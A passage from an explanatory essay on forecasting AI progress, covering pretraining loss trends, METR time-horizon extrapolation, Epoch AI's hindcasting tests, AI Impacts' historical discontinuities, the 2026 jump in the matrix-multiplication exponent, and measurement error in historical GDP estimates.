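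This measure doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and it doesn't require timing volunteers, but developers usually keep it secret. OpenAI's chief scientist broke with that practice in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is what to track.

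OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on the same sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

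In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted METR's two-part line to the data. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

These data could show a lasting change of rate beginning in February 2026 or a one-off catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and unused computing power to a few models in quick succession. If that is the whole explanation, the drop is closer to a discontinuity than to a lasting change of rate, and the line should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later,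 which fits this account. The sample of code is also small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

The forecast date depends heavily on which rate is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach the middle of that range in five months at the new rate or three years at the old one.

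Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on ECI. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at ECI's recent pace, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, expresses the same reservation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss does not reflect training after that stage.

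Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the capability gains that loss does not capture, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores among the reasoning models overall (95 percent range, 35 to 75). The result may not hold for the leading companies' models. If it does, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is a poor guide to the change in capability.

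ECI and METR's own capability index show no break like the one in the loss. On 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because loss concerns one token at a time, whereas a model can write many tokens to solve a problem, and models differ in how much they gain from doing so. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

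### A test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration by hindcasting, which is fairer than drawing a steeper line through the newest points.

The study used four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

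| Curve | Progress it implies |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant rate, after one possible jump and change of slope |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant rate after the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rate keeps rising, at a pace set by the exponent |
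| Exponential | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Infinite capability on a definite date |

If the logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line, the horizon itself grows exponentially. The lower curves imply superexponential growth, and the last is related to the equation von Foerster fitted to population.

Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured how far its predictions were from the later results. It then added the next model and repeated the process through the rest of the data. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. To avoid mistaking a burst of minor releases for faster progress, Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, for instance using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and its main conclusions were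 the same each time.

Three of the four measures gave strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The study therefore shows that progress sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up, which matters more for a forecast of the next few years.

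The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use that check as a reward in reinforcement learning. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three independent measures would be. Epoch AI's separate estimates date the change to roughly the same period but differ on its size. They put the increase in growth rate at 90 percent for ECI in April 2024 and 40 percent for METR's horizon that October.

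### From 16 hours to a working month

A forecaster with a current horizon and a doubling time can project when models will reach a longer horizon, such as one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. Suppose today's best model has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching one month would take log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings. That takes 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 if it doubles every seven. The table adds a faster rate, close to the one since 2024 in METR's January revision, and a starting horizon of one 40-hour week.

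| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |

An error in the starting horizon matters about as much as an error in the rate. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the forecast date moves later by one doubling time. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a month of work.

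In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If an estimated horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 is right, AI would reach one month by mid-2027 with a four-month doubling time. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, AI would get there in early 2028, before the original range begins.

All these dates assume a success rate of 50 percent. With an 80 percent horizon one-fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, an employer who wanted 80 percent success would have to wait another 2.3 doublings, which take 9 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

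### Whether the trend will bend

One reason to expect faster growth is that the risk of failure accumulates over long tasks. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If that chance is 5 percent, the model's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 13.5 hours. Reducing the chance to 4, 3, 2 and then 1 percent raises the horizon to about 17, 23, 34 and 69 hours. Each reduction is one percentage point, but the first lengthens the horizon by only a quarter, while the last doubles it. A model that caught all its own mistakes would have no limit on task length.

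Kwa and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of progress. In a sample of failed attempts, GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. But the illustration is too simple, because it implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent one, and the real ratio is smaller. If developers cut the failure rate by a constant percentage each year instead, the horizon would grow at an ordinary exponential rate.

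Others expect AI capability to grow faster than the current trend because AI will do more and more AI research. METR has found early evidence of this inside Anthropic. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as recently happened in mathematics.

The case for a slower rate is that reasoning models gave developers a gain they can't repeat. If reinforcement learning starts with 1 percent of the computing power for training, a developer can multiply that share by ten only twice. After that, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total computing power for training, and the horizon might return to roughly its earlier doubling time.

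The record of individual companies gives this some support. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that each company had one speed-up. ECI scores for OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and scores for Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's speed-up was a delayed gain from reasoning, and a single improvement looks like continuing acceleration because different companies led at different times. This explains the past slopes well, but it doesn't predict when a slowdown would come, and METR's November results don't show one.

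An upward bend makes little difference to short forecasts. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a month in 12 months, compared with 14 if every doubling took four months. Ten doublings, which would bring the horizon to about eight working years, would take 26 months instead of 40. A return to a seven-month doubling time would be easier to notice, since the horizon would grow 3.3-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Those outcomes differ by a factor of 2.4, but the upper limit of METR's revised range for Opus 4.5 was already 2.3 times its central estimate. Detecting even a return to the old rate could therefore take about a year and several models.

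## Estimating the chance and size of a sudden jump

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend, whether in world output or in METR's time horizon, assume that the next reading will follow on from the earlier ones. To allow for a sudden jump, they also have to estimate how often trends jump and how far. The research group AI Impacts collected past cases of such jumps to help judge whether AI was likely to progress abruptly.

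### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each data point, the researchers projected earlier progress along a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early the new value had arrived. In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year when a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

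They called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. They called it robust if they judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation. Of 39 large discontinuities, 14 were robust. Ten events produced those 14, some in more than one trend.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
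| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
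| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any year, or about 1 percent per decade. But these jumps were so big that they accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. A very small probability is therefore a reasonable starting point when planning for next year, but a jump deserves much more weight when the question is how the next large advance will arrive.

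The yearly figure averages the rates of the separate trends, and it depends heavily on the counting method. When the researchers pooled all the years of all the measures, the rate of discontinuities fell to about 0.02 percent, mainly because a few series cover thousands of years with poor data. When they counted by data point instead, 1.4 percent of new readings were large, robust jumps. At that rate, a series with ten new readings in a decade would have a 13 percent chance of at least one. This last method is useless for AI, because it would give a benchmark with 50 new results a year an even chance of a century-sized jump every year.

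All these rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose trends that it suspected contained jumps. It calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The rates are also biased downward somewhat, because the group followed some trends only briefly and may have missed earlier or later jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a discontinuity of ten years or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a commentary on the results by the project's lead researcher, reports that chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a reading four years ahead of the trend stands out.

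The kind of measure made a large difference. AI Impacts separated features, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well a thing does its main job.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Main performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
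| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

One possible reason is that people seldom push a mere feature as far as they could, so a single enthusiast or an unusual need can advance it a long way. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knew of was about one mile. It was inaccurate and carried little explosive, but Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians. By the same reasoning, a broad measure of the work AI can do should jump less often than a score for one narrow skill, though six performance trends are too few to establish this.

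### Jumps and changes of rate

Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year after that. Grace suggests that anyone who sees a discontinuity should expect further fast progress, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

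A jump is weaker evidence that a trend will change speed than "14 out of 15" suggests. That figure is the share of speed changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change of speed. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and most of these trends changed speed at some jump. But they had 88 discontinuities in total, and as few as 14 of these may have marked a change of speed.

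### When steady progress produces a jump

Two of the ten cases show how a record can jump without a jump in the underlying technology. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But early planes flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for 16 years before they could fly that far, and the first one to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner.

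In this threshold mechanism, progress on one dimension, here range, suddenly makes progress on another matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old technology gets 1 percent faster each year. A new one starts at the same speed and gets 10 percent faster each year, but takes 15 years to reach a usable range. By then it is (1.10 ÷ 1.01)^15, or 3.6, times as fast as the old technology, which would need about 129 years to catch up to that speed. From then on, the record rises by 10 percent a year instead of 1. The mechanism also explains why a jump and a change of rate often occur together.

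With missiles, the link between the two dimensions was a matter of physics. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers the ground at an average speed of

√(g × R ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the range. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 7,000 knots. Even a rocket with a tenth of that range must travel at about 2,200 knots, nearly eight times the speed of the airliner that held the military-payload record in 1945. A forecaster who plotted the range of rockets could thus have known, years before the Soviet R-7 flew in 1957, that the first one to cross an ocean would break the record by an enormous margin. The range trend would also have given a rough date. The R-7 cut the shortest time for a payload between Moscow and New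 York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

The warning came from measuring a rival that did not yet qualify, and the existing record for planes contained none of this information. Similarly, a forecaster of disk drives needed to look at drives below the trend.

There was no such warning before nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging electrons, whereas nuclear weapons split atomic nuclei, which physicists had only recently learned to do. There was no series of weaker nuclear bombs to extrapolate from, partly because a chain reaction requires a critical mass. Someone who knew the physics could have estimated the energy available, and someone who knew of the Manhattan Project could have counted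 its spending, about $23 billion in 2018 prices. But the project was secret, and by the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one.

Superconductors fall in between. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, which they had not expected to be a good candidate. The temperature was not far above the trend, but finding superconductivity in such a material suggested that the theory's limit might not hold. The following year researchers found a related ceramic that remained superconducting above 90 degrees on the same scale.

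### How large a jump is depends on the trend

The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest battleships. On a linear or exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years early. But the naval record looks more like a hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster fitted to population, and on that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one measures cargo capacity or weight.

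The fitted curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s, so a ship launched in 1858 could have been little more than a decade ahead of it, however large the ship was. Roodman's curve for world output also reaches infinity, in 2047, so no increase in output in 2026 could count as a jump of more than 21 years.

The hyperbola also removes every discontinuity of more than ten years from the naval record itself, but it failed badly as a forecast. On many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and its owners never filled its holds. A curve may remove past jumps by predicting future growth that cannot happen, so forecasters should report the size of a discontinuity together with the trend used to calculate it.

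The size of a jump also depends on the measure chosen. The first Atlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in speed for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were very powerful, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion.

### METR's search for faster discovery

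AI could cause jumps in other fields by making discoveries. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* collected public records from many of these fields and looked for a change of slope around January of that year.

Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, showed the sharpest change. The last column is calculated from METR's counts.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
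|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

These counts depend on how hard people search and how capable their tools are, and METR suggests that heavy spending on AI searches may explain part of the rise. The effect on actual attacks was smaller. In the first half of 2026, one database of all disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent over the previous six months, while its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had used grew by 10 percent.

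METR thought that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated. In 2026, AI helped settle three problems from long-standing lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but such lists are too short to give a reliable rate. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though not every paper contains a discovery.

METR found no clear change in the pace of algorithmic progress on the seven measures it followed, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed to progress on two of the measures without visibly changing either trend. METR found this surprising, given the many reports of AI improving algorithms, and noted that laboratories might be keeping their discoveries secret.

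One of the seven was the matrix-multiplication exponent. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns by the school method takes about n³ operations, and the exponent is the lowest power that any method can achieve as *n* grows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 mathematicians had proved that the exponent was below 2.371339. METR noted that humans had proved every improvement, and saw no sign of acceleration.

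### From 2.3712 to 2.25

Later in August, Google DeepMind and several academic researchers lowered the bound to 2.371177 with help from AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). The improvement was about one year's progress at the rate since 2010, so it seemed to confirm that AI was merely continuing the trend.

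*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics gave a bound on the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258 in late September and 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 6 October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) announced a bound of 2.37115924 from the older approach. That bound would have been a record a few weeks earlier.

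Zadeh's list of earlier records makes it possible to size the jump from August's 2.371177 to 2.25 against different periods.

| Period that sets the earlier rate | Average fall per year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.0206 | 6 years |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | 15 years |
| 2021–2024 | 0.0005 | about 240 years |
| 2010–2024 | 0.00017 | about 700 years |
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | about 1,000 years |

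Dividing the exponent's fall of 0.1212 by its previous average yearly fall gives the size of the jump in years of progress. Choosing the period for that average is harder. Progress had almost stopped in 1990, so the rate since then reflects what people had come to expect, and by that standard the jump was as large as most of those in AI Impacts' list. The rate since 1969 is higher because it includes the earlier bursts of progress that produced the record, so at that rate the jump equals fewer years of progress.

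Those bursts are a better guide than either average to the chance of another one. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage's bound lowered the record from 2.7799 to 2.522, more than twice the drop in 2026. That was the only step larger than 0.12 in the 55 years to 2024, which suggests a chance of about 2 percent a year, or 0.5 percent in three months. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single event, but it is almost twenty times the AI Impacts base rate. A forecaster who looked only at the period when the record was flat would have missed it.

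The new bound came from a different starting point. Every improvement of the previous forty years had used what mathematicians call the laser method, and recent ones had only refined the analysis of one construction from 1990. OpenAI's proof started from the multiplication of polynomials. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned it into an explicit algorithm, using a trick that obtains *c* + 2 polynomial products (one of them only in part) from *c* multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick gives exponents as close as one likes to

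(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With *c* = 9 this is 2.380, which would not have set a record. With *c* = 10 it is 2.367, lower than anything the older method had achieved. At *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows, so once somebody had the idea, they had little reason to stop at a small improvement.

Other mathematicians soon extended the result. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved it for every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and showed that the same ingredients could not give a lower exponent. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another, equally general proof. Maier reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 and said it had formalised the result in the proof checker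 Lean. If the exponent is exactly 9/4, the jump left no room to lower it further, so no faster trend can follow.

The improvement also had no effect on practical computing. For matrices with a million rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the number of operations by a factor of about five, but Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constant factors are enormous.

### What a forecaster could have known in August

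The exponent directly indicates progress in algorithms but only indirectly indicates progress in AI. Extrapolating it in August would have given a wrong forecast with a narrow margin of error. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk error, applied to the yearly changes since 2010, would have allowed a deviation of less than 0.001 over the following year.

Theoretical results gave better warning of a jump, though not of when it would come. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, had proved that a wide class of variants of the existing approach could never reach an exponent below 2.3078. A large jump therefore required a new idea. But Alman (2018), in *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication*, had shown only that a much broader family of methods, applied to the same construction, could not get below 2.16805. A forecaster who knew both results could have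 expected either tiny steps or a big one. An expert summary checked on 10 August, *Multiply n x n matrices in n^{2.371338} time*, came close to this view. It said that the current framework had little room left, suggested computer search for small gains, and listed other constructions worth trying.

Publication statistics showed little sign of a sudden jump until the summer. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined about 70,000 papers in June and found rapid growth in the number of papers on AI but little elsewhere. Mathematical papers contained no more theorems than before, and an AI reviewer found, if anything, more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones. The number of combinatorics papers had doubled by July, which was a first sign of change but did not show whether anyone was solving harder problems.

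The clearest warning came from measuring AI itself. In early August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its model Astra had found new results on ten open mathematical problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that the computing needed to find them would cost its customers roughly $2,000. At about $200 a problem, OpenAI could easily afford to try hundreds more, and it evidently did. The release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, including the 9/4 bound (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*).

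A lucky find in one field is unlikely to explain so many results at once, and the threshold mechanism fits better. AI's mathematical ability had been improving for some time without affecting the exponent, because a model that cannot find a new method does not improve the record. When models became good enough, records in many fields fell within weeks. Matrix multiplication also attracts attention partly because it jumped. A forecaster who had followed all seven of METR's algorithm series would have had seven chances to see a surprising jump.

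The comparison with missiles fails on timing because forecasters knew exactly how far a rocket had to fly to cross the Atlantic, whereas nobody knows how much ability an open problem requires until someone solves it. The evidence available in August therefore justified expecting several mathematical records to be broken soon, but it didn't show which ones.

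## Allowing for measurement error

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded value and the true value of what one meant to measure. Most series that forecasters use are estimates and so contain some error. Nobody counted the world's population in 1 CE, for example, and METR has not timed a person on every task in its set. The matrix-multiplication exponent is an exception, because mathematicians prove each bound. The effect of measurement error on a forecast depends on its pattern as well as its size, so a large constant error can do less harm than a small one that grows.

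### What an error does to a forecast

Random errors scatter readings on both sides of the true value. If they affect only the quantity the forecaster wants to predict, they widen the range of the forecast without pushing it up or down. Averaging reduces them, and the average of four independent readings has half the typical error of one.

Random error in an explanatory variable does more damage, because it makes a real relationship look weaker. Suppose economists compare firms to find out how much an extra weekly hour of AI use per worker adds to output. If firms misreport their hours, some light users will appear among the heavy users and some heavy users among the light ones, so the difference in output between the groups will shrink. In a large sample, if the errors are unrelated to true hours and to output, the estimated slope will be close to

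true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

where *V* is the variance of true hours across firms and *E* is the variance of the reporting errors. Statisticians call this bias towards zero attenuation. As an illustration, let true hours have a standard deviation of 4 and the errors a standard deviation of 3. The slope shrinks by a factor of 16 ÷ (16 + 9), or 0.64, so a true gain of 1 percent per hour looks like 0.64 percent. Surveying a hundred times as many firms would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Asking each firm twice and averaging the answers would halve *E*, if the errors were independent, and raise the estimate to 0.78 percent.

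A constant proportional error shifts the forecast date but doesn't change the estimated growth rate. If a quantity doubles every *d* months and every reading is too high by a factor of *k*, the quantity will reach a given target *d* × log₂(*k*) months later than forecast. A twofold error therefore shifts the date by one doubling time, however distant the target. An error in the estimated growth rate shifts the date more for more distant targets, as in this illustration for a forecaster who believes the doubling time is four months.

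| Doublings still needed | Delay if the true starting level is half the estimate | Delay if the true doubling time is five months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 4 months | 10 months |

After five years, the error in level would still be twofold, but the error in slope would have made the forecast eight times too high.

A measurement error that changes over time distorts the trend. Suppose AI models' true time horizon doubles every six months, and a test that was accurate a year ago has since come to overstate it by a factor of two. The true horizon doubled twice that year, but the measured horizon doubled three times. A forecaster would see the doubling time fall from six months to four and might expect the faster rate to continue.

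A forecaster can measure the wrong thing very precisely. Manufacturers knew the exact capacity of their disk drives, but capacity didn't show which firms would survive. If the measure stays in a constant ratio to the target, the mistake only shifts the forecast date. If the ratio drifts, the mistake also changes the slope of the trend. If the two have no stable relationship, extrapolating the measure is little help in forecasting the target.

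### How the ancient output figures were made

Historical estimates of gross world product (GWP) contain all these kinds of error. Roodman, who fitted a superexponential curve to twelve thousand years of output, built each early figure by multiplying population by income per person. His population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 compilation by McEvedy and Jones. He assumed that income per person in 10,000 BCE was at a subsistence level of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars. His income estimates for 1 CE, 1000 CE and a series of dates from 1500 on come from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

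Roodman fills the gaps in income before 1500 by assuming that income moved with population. World population grew from 265 million in the year 1000 to 438 million in 1500, while income per person rose from $453 to $625. By 1300 population had reached 360 million, which is 61 percent of the way on a logarithmic scale. Moving income per person the same proportion of the way gives $551 for 1300. Of the 21 values before 1500 in his preferred series, 18 use an income interpolated this way.

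The method can get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, because fewer people shared the land. But world population fell between 1300 and 1400, so Roodman's interpolated income falls too, from $551 to $541.

The population figures are also less independent than they look. Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman notes that successive writers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Errors can therefore persist for a long time. One 1984 paper put the human population of half a million to a million years ago at 0.5 million, but Roodman found that its own assumptions about inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson had preferred the lower figure for his history of growth modes.

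To allow for this, Roodman borrowed error ranges from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use. He wrote each range as a fraction *h* and gave each observation a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2h²). The formula doubles h² because he models the change from one observation to the next, which contains the errors of both. The last two columns of the table follow from his formulas.

| Year | HYDE's error range | Weight in the fit | Factor in Roodman's test |
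|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 0.995 | 1.05 |
| 2000 | ±1% | nearly 1 | 1.01 |

HYDE doesn't give the probability that the true values lie within these ranges. Taken literally, the range for 10,000 BCE includes a world population of zero.

### Roodman's test and what it leaves out

Roodman then asked what would happen if the early figures were all wrong in the same direction. He divided every value by e^h, which lowers output in 10,000 BCE from $1.6 billion to about $0.6 billion but barely changes the modern figures. This moved the median year in which the model predicts infinite output from 2047 to 2050, while multiplying by e^h instead moved it to 2043. The shifts are small partly because a factor of 2.7 is small compared with the series' 46,000-fold growth.

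Other choices mattered much more.

| Change to the analysis | Median year before | Median year after |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the early output figures | 2047 | 2050 |
| Raise the early output figures | 2047 | 2043 |
| Start in 1 million BCE | 2047 | 2041 |
| Use annual data after 1950 | 2047 | 2073 |
| Make both of these changes to the sample | 2047 | 2060 |
| End the data in 2000 | 2047 | 2031 |
| Switch to Bradford De Long's output series, with both series ending in 2000 | 2031 | 2022 |
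| Fit income per person instead of output | 2047 | 2028 |

Using annual data moves the date by 26 years, more than six times the larger shift in the error test. The row for data ending in 2000 is also worrying. In 2000 the model would have put infinite output 31 years away. By 2019 it was still 28 years away, because two more readings of ordinary growth had delayed the date by 16 years. The last row uses income per person, which Roodman thinks suits his equation less well than output does, so it is a weaker forecast, but it shows how much the date depends on the choice of measure.

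Because the test moves all the early values together, it cannot show the effect of errors that vary from one date to the next. Suppose true output was 100, 110 and 121 at the start of three successive centuries, which is steady growth of 10 percent a century. If a historian estimates the middle value as 121, growth appears to be 21 percent and then zero. A single bad estimate distorts growth in two periods, in opposite directions, and can create or hide an acceleration. This matters for the dispute between Roodman and Garfinkel over whether growth sped up steadily before 1700 or jumped later.

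The test also assumes that the modern figures are nearly right. A uniform error, such as every figure since 10,000 BCE being double the true value, would not change the predicted date, because the date depends on the growth rate and on *B*, which measures how strongly growth responds to size. But an error in recent growth would change the date.

### What price indices miss

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing what people spend by a price index. If a product improves and the index doesn't allow for it, real output omits the improvement. Nordhaus used the history of lighting to demonstrate this problem in a 1997 study. People buy candles, lamps and electricity to get light, which has a physical unit. Nordhaus could therefore compare the price of light with conventional price indices, and found that the indices had not captured most of the fall in its price.

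For example, suppose a candle costs 10 cents and gives 100 units of light, while an electric bulb costs 50 cents, including electricity, and gives 5,000 units. The price per unit falls by a factor of ten when a household switches to bulbs. A statistician who tracks the price of candles before the switch and the price of bulbs after it, and joins the two series as if the price of light had not changed at the switch, will record none of that fall. A household that spends $10 a year on lighting before and after the switch will seem to consume the same amount of light, although it consumes ten times as much after switching.

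Nobody knows how large the omission is across the whole economy. De Long made a rough allowance for it by adding a quadrupling to the growth of world output between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Roodman left out this adjustment because products also improved between 800 and 1800, by an amount he could not estimate.

An omission of that size would matter more than the errors in ancient data that he tested. If true growth is 3.7 percent a year rather than 3, the wait until infinite output falls from 61 years to 49 when *B* is 0.55. The same omission could delay recognition of an AI boom. If a subscription costs the same each year while the model behind it gets much better, statisticians have to decide how much of the improvement to count as extra output.

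### How uncertain a time horizon is

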